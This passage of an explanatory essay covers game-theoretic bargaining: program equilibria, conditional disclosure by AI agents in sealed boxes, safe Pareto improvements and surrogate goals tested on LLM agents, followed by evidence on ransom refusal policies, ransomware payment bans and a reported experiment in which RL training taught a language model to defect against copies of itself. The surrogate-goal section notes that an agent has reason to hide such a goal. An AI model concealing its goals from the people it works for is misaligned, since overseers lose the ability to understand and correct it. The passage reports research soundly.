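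The program is fragile, since one extra space in the code would make both sides defect. In 2019 Caspar Oesterheld proposed a more tolerant program, which cooperates outright with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it simulates how the other program would respond to it and copies that choice. When two such programs meet, each simulation starts another, but sooner or later one cooperates outright, and the programs copy that answer back up the chain. If ε is 1 per cent, the chain is about 100 steps long on average. Against Oesterheld's program, one that always defects gets 3 with probability 0.01 and 1 with probability 0.99, an average of 1.02, so it does worse than one that cooperates.

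These programs turn mutual defection into cooperation, but they don't determine who gets the desert. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, trace this limitation to results known as folk theorems. With such commitments, any achievable payoffs can be an equilibrium as long as each player gets at least what it could guarantee itself alone. In the desert game that guarantee is 0, so suitable programs could give the desert to either country or divide it. If Aliceland and Bobbesia each submit a program that claims the desert and responds to disagreement by sending an army, they are back at −3 each. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* adds that readable code may make aggressive commitments, as well as cooperative ones, more credible and so more attractive.

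### Revealing a secret on conditions

DiGiovanni and Clifton use similar programs to deal with private information, which can cause a war even when both sides would prefer a settlement. They adapt an example from Slantchev and Tarar in which a country offers its neighbour a share of some territory, and the two countries fight if the neighbour refuses. The country making the offer doesn't know whether the neighbour's army is strong.

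Suppose, for example, that the territory is worth 1, war costs each side 0.1, and the neighbour would win 60 per cent of the time with a strong army and 20 per cent with a weak one. A strong neighbour expects 0.5 from fighting and a weak one 0.1, so these are the smallest shares they will accept. If the country offers 0.1, it keeps 0.9 when the neighbour is weak, but when the neighbour is strong it has to fight and expects 0.3. If it offers 0.5, it keeps 0.5 in either case. The low offer is better on average unless the country is at least two-thirds confident that the neighbour is strong, so strong neighbours often end up in a war.

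A strong neighbour could let inspectors in to prove its strength, but they would also discover a weak point in its defences, and the country could then make a sneak attack. If the neighbour would lose 0.2 in the attack, even a share of 0.6 would leave it with 0.4, which is less than it expects from war. It therefore keeps the inspectors out.

With conditional disclosure, the neighbour's program admits the inspectors only if the country's program will offer a strong neighbour 0.6 and leave the weak point alone. A strong neighbour then gets 0.6 instead of 0.5, and the country keeps 0.4 instead of 0.3. A weak neighbour can't pretend to be strong, because the inspectors would see its army, but it can still get the same 0.1 as before.

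Two programs that each wait for the other to disclose could wait forever. DiGiovanni and Clifton avoid this by having each program disclose and cooperate unconditionally with a small probability ε, using a shared random signal so that both do it at the same time. A cheat can exploit this, but can gain at most (1 − ε)⁻² − 1 times the largest payoff in the game. If ε is 1 per cent, the limit is about 2 per cent of that payoff.

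Each side must also be sure that the other is running the code it has shown. Showing the code may reveal the secret, so DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that artificial agents could put copies of themselves in a sealed box, where the copies inspect each other and report only what the programs permit. They say that neither human institutions nor the AI systems of 2023 had the transparency this requires. Separately developed systems might not understand each other's commitments. The two sides must still agree on which settlement their programs should aim for.

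### Safe Pareto improvements

If Aliceland and Bobbesia each expect the other to back down, each expects a payoff of 2, and no settlement gives both of them that much. Oesterheld and Conitzer look for agreements that leave both sides at least as well off as the original game would have, however it turned out. They call such an agreement a *safe Pareto improvement*, after the economic term for a change that makes someone better off and nobody worse off.

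In the story, each country's parliament appoints a commission to decide what to do. A country could also claim the desert by sending only its leader, without an army. No commission would normally choose this, because a country without an army gets −5 if the other has one. The parliaments agree to forbid armies and let each commission choose only whether its leader claims the desert. They also tell the commissions to treat a clash between the leaders as if it were as bad as war. Each parliament's instructions apply only if the other gives the same ones.

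| Choice | Payoffs in the original game | Payoffs the commissions are told to use | What the countries really get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only Aliceland demands | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only Bobbesia demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Neither demands | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The argument assumes that the commissions never choose an option if a different one would be better no matter what the other side does, and that they play two games with the same structure in the same way. If both assumptions hold, whichever country would have got the desert before still gets it, and a harmless quarrel replaces any war that would have happened.

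Neither parliament needs to know how likely a clash is. If each commission would have demanded the desert a quarter of the time, as in the game's only symmetric equilibrium, war would have followed one time in 16, and each country would have averaged 0.75, compared with 1 under the agreement. If both commissions were certain to make the demand, the agreement would raise each country's payoff from −3 to 1.

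Outsiders may find it hard to check what a commission has been told to value. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) therefore studies improvements that use only commitments others can verify afterwards, such as disarmament. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024), by DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, uses programs that can renegotiate. Each program keeps its original strategy, but if the two strategies would lead to a wasteful outcome and both programs are designed to renegotiate, they switch to an outcome that is better for both players. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) extends the reasoning to improvements by any standard, including standards other than the players' own payoffs.

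Sauerberg and Oesterheld have the players bargain in a *token game*. The players write their choices on paper, and earlier commitments determine the outcome of each combination. In one example, the original game is Chicken, but the second player can also concede, which gives the first player 8 and the second player nothing. The second player would never concede in the original game, because swerving is always better. But conceding produces a total payoff of 8, more than any other outcome, so both players can gain by agreeing to it and sharing the payoff.

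| Choice | Original payoffs | Token game |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

If only the first player writes "dare", for instance, the second player concedes and the first hands over 3 of the 8. If both write "dare", a random draw decides whether they crash, which happens five times in 12, or both swerve. Each payoff in the token game is half the original plus 2.5, so the players have the same incentives as before. In randomly generated games, Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that allowing payments made safe improvements substantially more common and larger. The players can also sell an outsider a contract whose payout depends on the token game's outcome. With such contracts, safe improvements exist in almost every game where the players' total payoff isn't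 fixed.

### Surrogate goals

A target can use the same idea against threats by acquiring a *surrogate goal*, which gives a threatener something harmless to threaten. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld proposed this in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named it the following year in a blog post, *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*. In the post, Baumann imagines someone who comes to care intensely about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across. An extortionist can then threaten to make the sphere instead of threatening to kill her. If she refuses and he carries out the threat, the result is a sphere rather than her death.

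*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives a commercial example. Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Bob has an AI agent that decides for him, and he tells it to care as much about Alice burning $100 as about her spending it on the advertisements. Suppose that leaving the market would cost Bob $300 and earn Alice $200, that the advertisements would cost Bob $1,000, and that his agent gives in to either threat 60 per cent of the time. In each pair of payoffs, Alice's comes first.

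| | Alice threatens advertisements | Alice threatens to burn $100 |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's agent gives in | 200, −300 | 200, −300 |
| Bob's agent refuses | −100, −1,000 | −100, 0 |
| Average | 80, −580 | 80, −180 |

Alice loses nothing by making the harmless threat, and Bob's average loss falls by $400. With a surrogate goal, Bob's agent still gives in as often as before, whereas a policy of refusing would take away Alice's $80 and might give her a reason to punish Bob for adopting it.

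As it stands, Alice has no reason to prefer the harmless threat of burning money to the threat of advertisements. Bob could give her one by making his agent slightly less willing to give in to threats of advertisements. If the agent gave in to them only 59 per cent of the time, they would be worth $77 to Alice, and she would threaten to burn money instead.

Bob has to leave the decision to an agent that takes the surrogate goal as seriously as the original, and Alice has to believe that it does. Bob is tempted to have his agent stand firm against threats that can't hurt him, but if the agent gave in to money-burning only half the time, that threat would be worth $50 to Alice, and she would go back to advertisements. Baumann notes that anyone who has acquired such a goal has a reason to hide it, since revealing it invites threats. It is therefore easier to announce the goal before adopting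 it.

The harmless threat must also be about as easy to make as the harmful one, for every potential threatener and as circumstances change. If platinum became cheap, extortion would become more attractive, and if it became scarce, extortionists would return to death threats. Baumann adds in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that the two sides usually don't know exactly how attractive each kind of threat is. A threatener may also threaten both goals at once to apply as much pressure as possible.

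Yudkowsky independently considered a similar idea and objected that the modified agent wouldn't want to stay as it was. Once it cared about platinum spheres, it would have a reason to protect that goal with another surrogate, or to drop the goal. Baumann replies that the agent could commit not to change its goals again. An agent that chooses policies wouldn't need to change its goals, because it could respond to threats about spheres as if it cared about spheres.

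Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues tested whether language models could respond this way, using 101 invented scenarios that each had an ordinary threat and an equivalent threat to burn money. Simply telling a model to adopt the surrogate goal worked poorly, but a three-step method worked much better. The model first decided whether a scenario contained a surrogate threat, then translated it into the ordinary threat, and finally responded to the translation in a fresh context, without knowing that the original was harmless. Fine-tuning made a model respond to surrogate threats as it did to ordinary ones about as well as the three-step method did, but it had more side effects when money was at risk for other reasons, such as a fire.

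The experiments used older models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and allowed only two responses, giving in or refusing. A real business could also answer hostile advertisements with its own advertising campaign, but it isn't clear what the equivalent response to someone burning their own money would be.

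## Evidence from hostage-taking, ransomware and language models

Some governments refuse to pay ransoms for their citizens while others reportedly pay, so we can test the case for refusing against kidnappers' behavior. If kidnappers predict who will pay and choose victims accordingly, we would expect them to take more people from countries that pay, and fewer from a country once they believe it will refuse. Ransomware gangs also choose their victims, and several governments have tried to influence that choice by forbidding public bodies to pay.

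### Concessions and later kidnappings

In 2012 David Cohen, a US undersecretary responsible for terrorism and financial intelligence, said that hostage-takers seemed to prefer not to take Americans or Britons because they expected no ransom. Patrick Brandt, Justin George and Todd Sandler tested this claim in a 2016 paper. According to *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?* (Jenkins 2018), a review for the RAND Corporation, they compared three groups of countries: the United States and the United Kingdom, which advertise that they don't pay; the rest of the European Union; and ten "concessionaires" whose governments reportedly do pay, including France, Germany, Italy and Spain. The last two groups overlap, since most of the concessionaires are EU members.

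The table gives the share of cases in which kidnappers obtained a concession, whoever made it.

| Hostages' nationality | 1978–2000 | 2001–2013 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 23.1% | 10.7% |
| United Kingdom | 10.9% | 10.4% |
| Rest of the European Union | 18.8% | 21.1% |
| Concessionaires | 20.2% | 23.8% |

Brandt, George and Sandler used a Bayesian Poisson change-point model, which treats the number of kidnappings in each period as varying randomly around an average rate and estimates when the pattern shifted. They concluded that kidnappers' successes in obtaining concessions encouraged 64 to 87 per cent more kidnappings between 2001 and 2013, depending on the group of countries, and 26 to 57 per cent more from 1978 to 2013. They estimated that concessions raised the median rate of kidnapping by 80 per cent for the European Union after 2006 and by 72 per cent for the group of countries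 that made concessions after 2008. They also estimated that the United States and the United Kingdom avoided an 87 per cent increase by refusing to make concessions.

These are large effects for a fairly small difference in behaviour. Even when the hostage's country advertised a refusal to make concessions, kidnappers got something about one time in ten. At that rate, by the blackmailer's calculation, taking an American is worthwhile if the gain from a concession is more than about 8.3 times the loss from a failed kidnapping. For a citizen of a country that makes concessions, 3.2 times is enough. A kidnapper who stands to gain five times the loss would therefore take a French hostage but not an American one, while one who stands to gain twenty times the loss would take either.

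Concessions were not made at random, so part of the correlation may have a common cause, as in the smoking lesion problem. A kidnapping group that grows stronger can both win more concessions and take more hostages. Jenkins calls the findings robust but thinks other circumstances need a closer look. For instance, al-Qaeda's kidnappers were active in former French North Africa after 2001, where Europeans were easier to find than Americans or Britons.

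Events in South America around 1970 support the claim that concessions attract kidnappers. In September 1969, Brazilian guerrillas kidnapped the US ambassador, and the government freed 15 prisoners to get him back. It freed 40 for the German ambassador in June 1970, and 70 for the Swiss ambassador, whom guerrillas kidnapped that December. In Argentina, the government refused to concede but companies paid, so the guerrillas switched from officials to executives. Their demands rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions. The government's refusal may have protected its officials, but partly by making executives more attractive targets.

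Uruguay's government also refused, but kidnappings continued there, many of them for publicity. By the mid-1970s, kidnappings had declined in all three countries, regardless of government policy. Jenkins attributes the decline mainly to the suppression, often brutal, of the groups responsible.

### Why a refusal may not deter

Jenkins finds little historical evidence that the American policy has reduced kidnappings of Americans. The Global Terrorism Database lists 356 kidnappings of US nationals between 1970 and 2016, compared with 149 for the United Kingdom, 143 for France and 108 for Germany. Of these four countries, the United States and the United Kingdom have the clearest policies of refusing ransoms. In a 2015 West Point study, Seth Loertscher and Daniel Milton found little sign that jihadist groups chose victims by nationality. In 2017 Christopher Mellon, Peter Bergen and David Sterman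 of New America, a think tank, examined the cases of 1,185 Western hostages and found no clear link between a country's ransom policy and the number of its citizens taken hostage.

Counts like these are a weak test, because they don't show how many people from each country were within kidnappers' reach. If four times as many Americans as Germans worked in dangerous places, 356 kidnappings against 108 would mean that each American ran a slightly lower risk. The two sides also make different comparisons. Kidnappers may take more Americans than anyone else and still take fewer than they would if the US government paid. Brandt, George and Sandler tried to estimate the effect of paying on the number of kidnappings, which a ranking by nationality can't show.

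There is also good reason to think a refusal might have little effect, since kidnappers may not know whom they are taking. Loertscher and Milton think that many victims were in the wrong place at the wrong time, and criminal gangs sometimes seize anyone they can and sell the hostages to terrorists. A kidnapper who can't tell foreigners apart will value each of them at the average for all foreigners. Suppose ten countries have equally many citizens in a region, and nine of them pay equal ransoms. The tenth country's refusal lowers the average ransom by a tenth, which makes kidnapping any foreigner slightly less profitable but leaves its own citizens no safer than the others.

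This could reconcile much of the evidence, because concessions would encourage kidnapping in general without making the citizens of paying countries more likely to be the victims. Loertscher and Milton accept that ransoms may have encouraged groups to expand in this way. But this explanation would not account for why Brandt, George and Sandler found an advantage for Americans and Britons in particular.

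Kidnappers may also doubt that the policy is real. In the 1980s the Reagan administration secretly sold arms to Iran in exchange for help freeing Americans held in Lebanon. As the arms arrived, the kidnappers released some hostages and took others. Jenkins says some terrorists believe hostage rescues are a cover for secret deals.

The US government's refusal to pay ransoms has never covered private payments. Unknown perpetrators, most of whom seem to have been criminals who wanted cash, carried out 118 of the 356 kidnappings of Americans. Such kidnappers need to predict whether anyone will pay, which may depend on the victim's family or employer. They can therefore have good reason to expect a ransom even when the government is sincere about refusing.

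Other kidnappers don't need a concession. They may want publicity, a shield against bombing or a higher standing among rival groups. Some make demands they expect a government to reject, so that they can blame it when they kill the hostage. If kidnappers gain from a refusal, h in the threat game is negative, and they will act even if certain that nobody will pay.

The likelihood of punishment seems to matter more than ransom policy. American families routinely pay ransoms in domestic kidnappings, often with the FBI's help, but such kidnappings are uncommon because the police usually catch the kidnappers. Kidnappers who are caught face prison whether or not the family pays, so the risk of prison can deter even people who are confident of getting the money.

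### What refusing costs the hostages

In the West Point data, jihadist groups killed 47 per cent of their American hostages, 32 per cent of their British ones and 12 per cent of other Westerners. In the New America study, eight in ten EU hostages of such groups went free, compared with one in four Americans and one in three Britons. Ransom policy probably explains only part of these differences, since the groups were also intensely hostile to the United States and had been at war with it.

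We can combine these figures with those of Brandt, George and Sandler for a rough comparison of policies. If paying raises kidnappings by 87 per cent, then for every 100 hostages taken from a country that pays, a similar country that refuses would have about 53 taken (100/1.87). At the West Point death rates, 12 of the 100 would die, and about 25 of the 53. On these assumptions, refusing would save lives only if fewer than about 22 per cent of the refusing country's hostages died.

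This comparison is unfair to refusal because it attributes the whole difference in death rates to the policy and ignores people who die in attacks that ransoms pay for. That omission is serious because Jenkins says the main aim of American policy has shifted from deterring kidnappers to denying terrorists money. Still, the figures show that refusal can deter kidnappers and yet be a bad policy for the people it is meant to protect.

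### How often victims of ransomware pay

Ransomware gangs can lock an organisation's files, and they can also steal its data and demand money to keep it private. *On the Economics of Ransomware* (2017) models a victim who pays if the demand is no higher than the expected loss from the attack. An agent who follows CDT would do the same if no later attacker was watching.

Nobody has a reliable figure for how often real victims pay. The Home Office's *Ransomware consultation options assessment* (2025) assumes payment rates of 11, 22 and 33 per cent for the United Kingdom. The lowest comes from a security company, the highest is the National Crime Agency's estimate of how many victims engaged with the criminals, whether or not they paid, and the central figure is the midpoint of the two.

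Even the lowest rate could make attacks profitable. If 11 per cent of victims pay, a gang profits if the ransom is more than about eight times what a failed attack costs it, and if 33 per cent pay, the ransom only has to be more than about twice that cost. Criminals can now get ready-made malware for a share of the proceeds, so a failed attack may cost them very little, just as the blackmailer had only $10 to lose.

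For some victims, refusing may be the better act even after the attack. The Home Office cites industry research from 2023 in which firms that paid had average costs of $5.06 million, not counting the ransom, and firms that refused had $5.17 million. A firm facing those average costs would save money by paying only if the ransom was below $110,000. But firms with good backups are presumably more likely to refuse, and they would recover cheaply anyway, so the firms that paid may have saved more than $110,000 before the ransom. Good backups are therefore another defence, because a victim who has them has so little to lose that CDT itself recommends refusing.

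### Bans on payment

A legal ban on paying ransoms is a commitment that CDT can recommend. Once paying is illegal, a hospital administrator who considers only the effects of her own choice has a new reason to refuse. According to The Record's *An inside look into states' efforts to ban gov't ransomware payments*, a North Carolina official said that the state's law takes the decision "off the table" and removes the incentive to attack public bodies.

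North Carolina was the first US state to ban public bodies from paying ransoms. StateScoop reported that its law covers the whole public sector, including schools and the state university. The law also forbids communicating with the attackers. Florida followed in July 2022. Mondaq's *Florida Follows North Carolina in Prohibiting State Agencies from Paying Ransoms* notes that the Florida law appears to exclude school districts and universities, and to let officials talk to attackers to gather information or gain time. By July 2024 Tennessee had also restricted public payments, according to the Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor (2024), while private firms across the country generally remained free to pay.

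The Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware* (2026), published on 3 December, announces that the United Kingdom plans to go further and ban ransom payments by the public sector and by operators of critical infrastructure such as power stations and transport hubs. Other medium and large organisations would have to report attacks but could still pay.

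An attacker can recognise a hospital or a school, but the UK government will not publish a list of the infrastructure firms that its ban on ransom payments covers. *UK moves forward on ransomware ban, waters down reporting requirements* (Martin, 2026) reports that a government spokesperson gave no answer when asked how the ban would deter attackers who can't tell whether a victim may pay. If attackers don't know that the ban covers a firm, it binds the firm without discouraging the attack, just as the doomsday machine in *Dr. Strangelove* fails to deter because it is secret.

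The ban's effect also depends on whether gangs choose their victims. The Home Office thinks there is little risk that the ban will drive attacks towards organisations that can still pay, because most attacks are opportunistic. But gangs that attack whoever is vulnerable won't avoid hospitals either, so the ban could then work only by making ransomware less profitable overall. Suppose that 22 per cent of victims now pay, and that the ban covers a fifth of victims, who pay as often as the rest, and stops all their payments. The overall rate would fall to 17.6 per cent, and gangs would collect a fifth less per attack on average. Everyone would benefit a little from the weaker incentive to attack, but the victims covered by the ban would suffer the harm that comes from refusing to pay.

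The Home Office's *Government response to ransomware legislative proposals* (2025) reports that 72 per cent of survey respondents supported the ban and 60 per cent expected it to deter attacks on the organisations it covers. These respondents volunteered, and their expectations aren't evidence that the ban will work. Several understandably wanted exceptions where refusing to pay would have severe consequences, such as in hospitals, but attackers who knew about the exceptions would also know which victims were both desperate and allowed to pay.

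### What a ban could show

If payments fall after a ban, that shows that victims are obeying it or hiding their payments better, not that gangs have been deterred. To measure deterrence, one needs to know how many attacks would have happened without the ban. Simply comparing attacks before and after could mislead. British organisations reported 511 ransomware incidents to the data protection regulator in the second quarter of 2023 and 211 in the third, a fall of 59 per cent. If a ban had begun that July, it would have seemed to cause the fall.

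The British plan could also make recorded attacks rise even if the true number falls, because it introduces compulsory reporting for many organisations alongside the ban. The Home Office warns that it may be unable to measure any drop in payments, because underreporting leaves it without a true baseline.

Existing policy offers modest evidence on deterrence, showing that an official refusal to pay doesn't stop every attack. Central government money already can't go towards ransoms, and the Home Office assumes in its calculations that public bodies don't pay. Yet its central estimate, based on five years of reports, is that government bodies, regulators and organisations in health and justice suffer about 86 incidents a year. Gangs may not know about the refusal, may doubt it, or may profit by selling the stolen data.

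Differences between American states would allow a better test. If bans on ransom payments deter attacks, attacks on schools should fall in North Carolina, whose ban covers schools, relative to Florida, whose ban apparently doesn't. A rise in attacks on private firms in North Carolina would suggest that gangs had moved on to victims who could legally pay. Researchers would need consistent reporting in both states and enough attacks to distinguish a real change from chance.

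Repeat attacks could provide another test, and the Home Office plans to treat a fall in them as a sign of success. When a gang returns to victims who paid, it is using their past payment as the best available evidence that they will pay again. But a firm that had to pay may also have had weak security, so researchers would have to compare payers with refusers who were equally easy to attack.

### Language models

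A language model's answers about which decision theory is right can conflict with the choices it makes in decision problems, so the two need separate tests. In 2024 Caspar Oesterheld and co-authors published a dataset of questions about Newcomb-like problems. Its section on attitudes has 130 questions, and answers are classified as agreeing with EDT only, CDT only, both or neither.

*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL* describes a 2026 experiment on whether training a model's choices also changes its opinions. The experimenters trained Kimi K2.6, a Chinese language model, on prisoner's dilemmas against copies of itself. Each copy got 1 if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. If only one defected, it got 2 and the other lost 1. They scored each answer by its average payoff against other answers from the same model. Defecting never scored below the average, whatever the mix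 of answers, so training taught Kimi to defect, although all the copies would have done better if they had all cooperated.

After training, Kimi was also 3.4 times as likely to name CDT as the correct theory. On the 2024 dataset, 24 answers moved from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and two moved the other way. Kimi's stated views depended heavily on wording, however. It called cooperation with a twin irrational in 18 of 20 answers, but when it was asked whether LessWrong, whose users mostly favour cooperating, recommended irrational behaviour in that game, all 20 answers were no.

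Training need not favour the choices prescribed by CDT. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built a learning agent that makes the more profitable choice in Newcomb's problem, though it is not a language model (*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*).

Two other language models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, said they preferred FDT in all 100 of their answers, but this stated preference doesn't show whether either would refuse a blackmailer.
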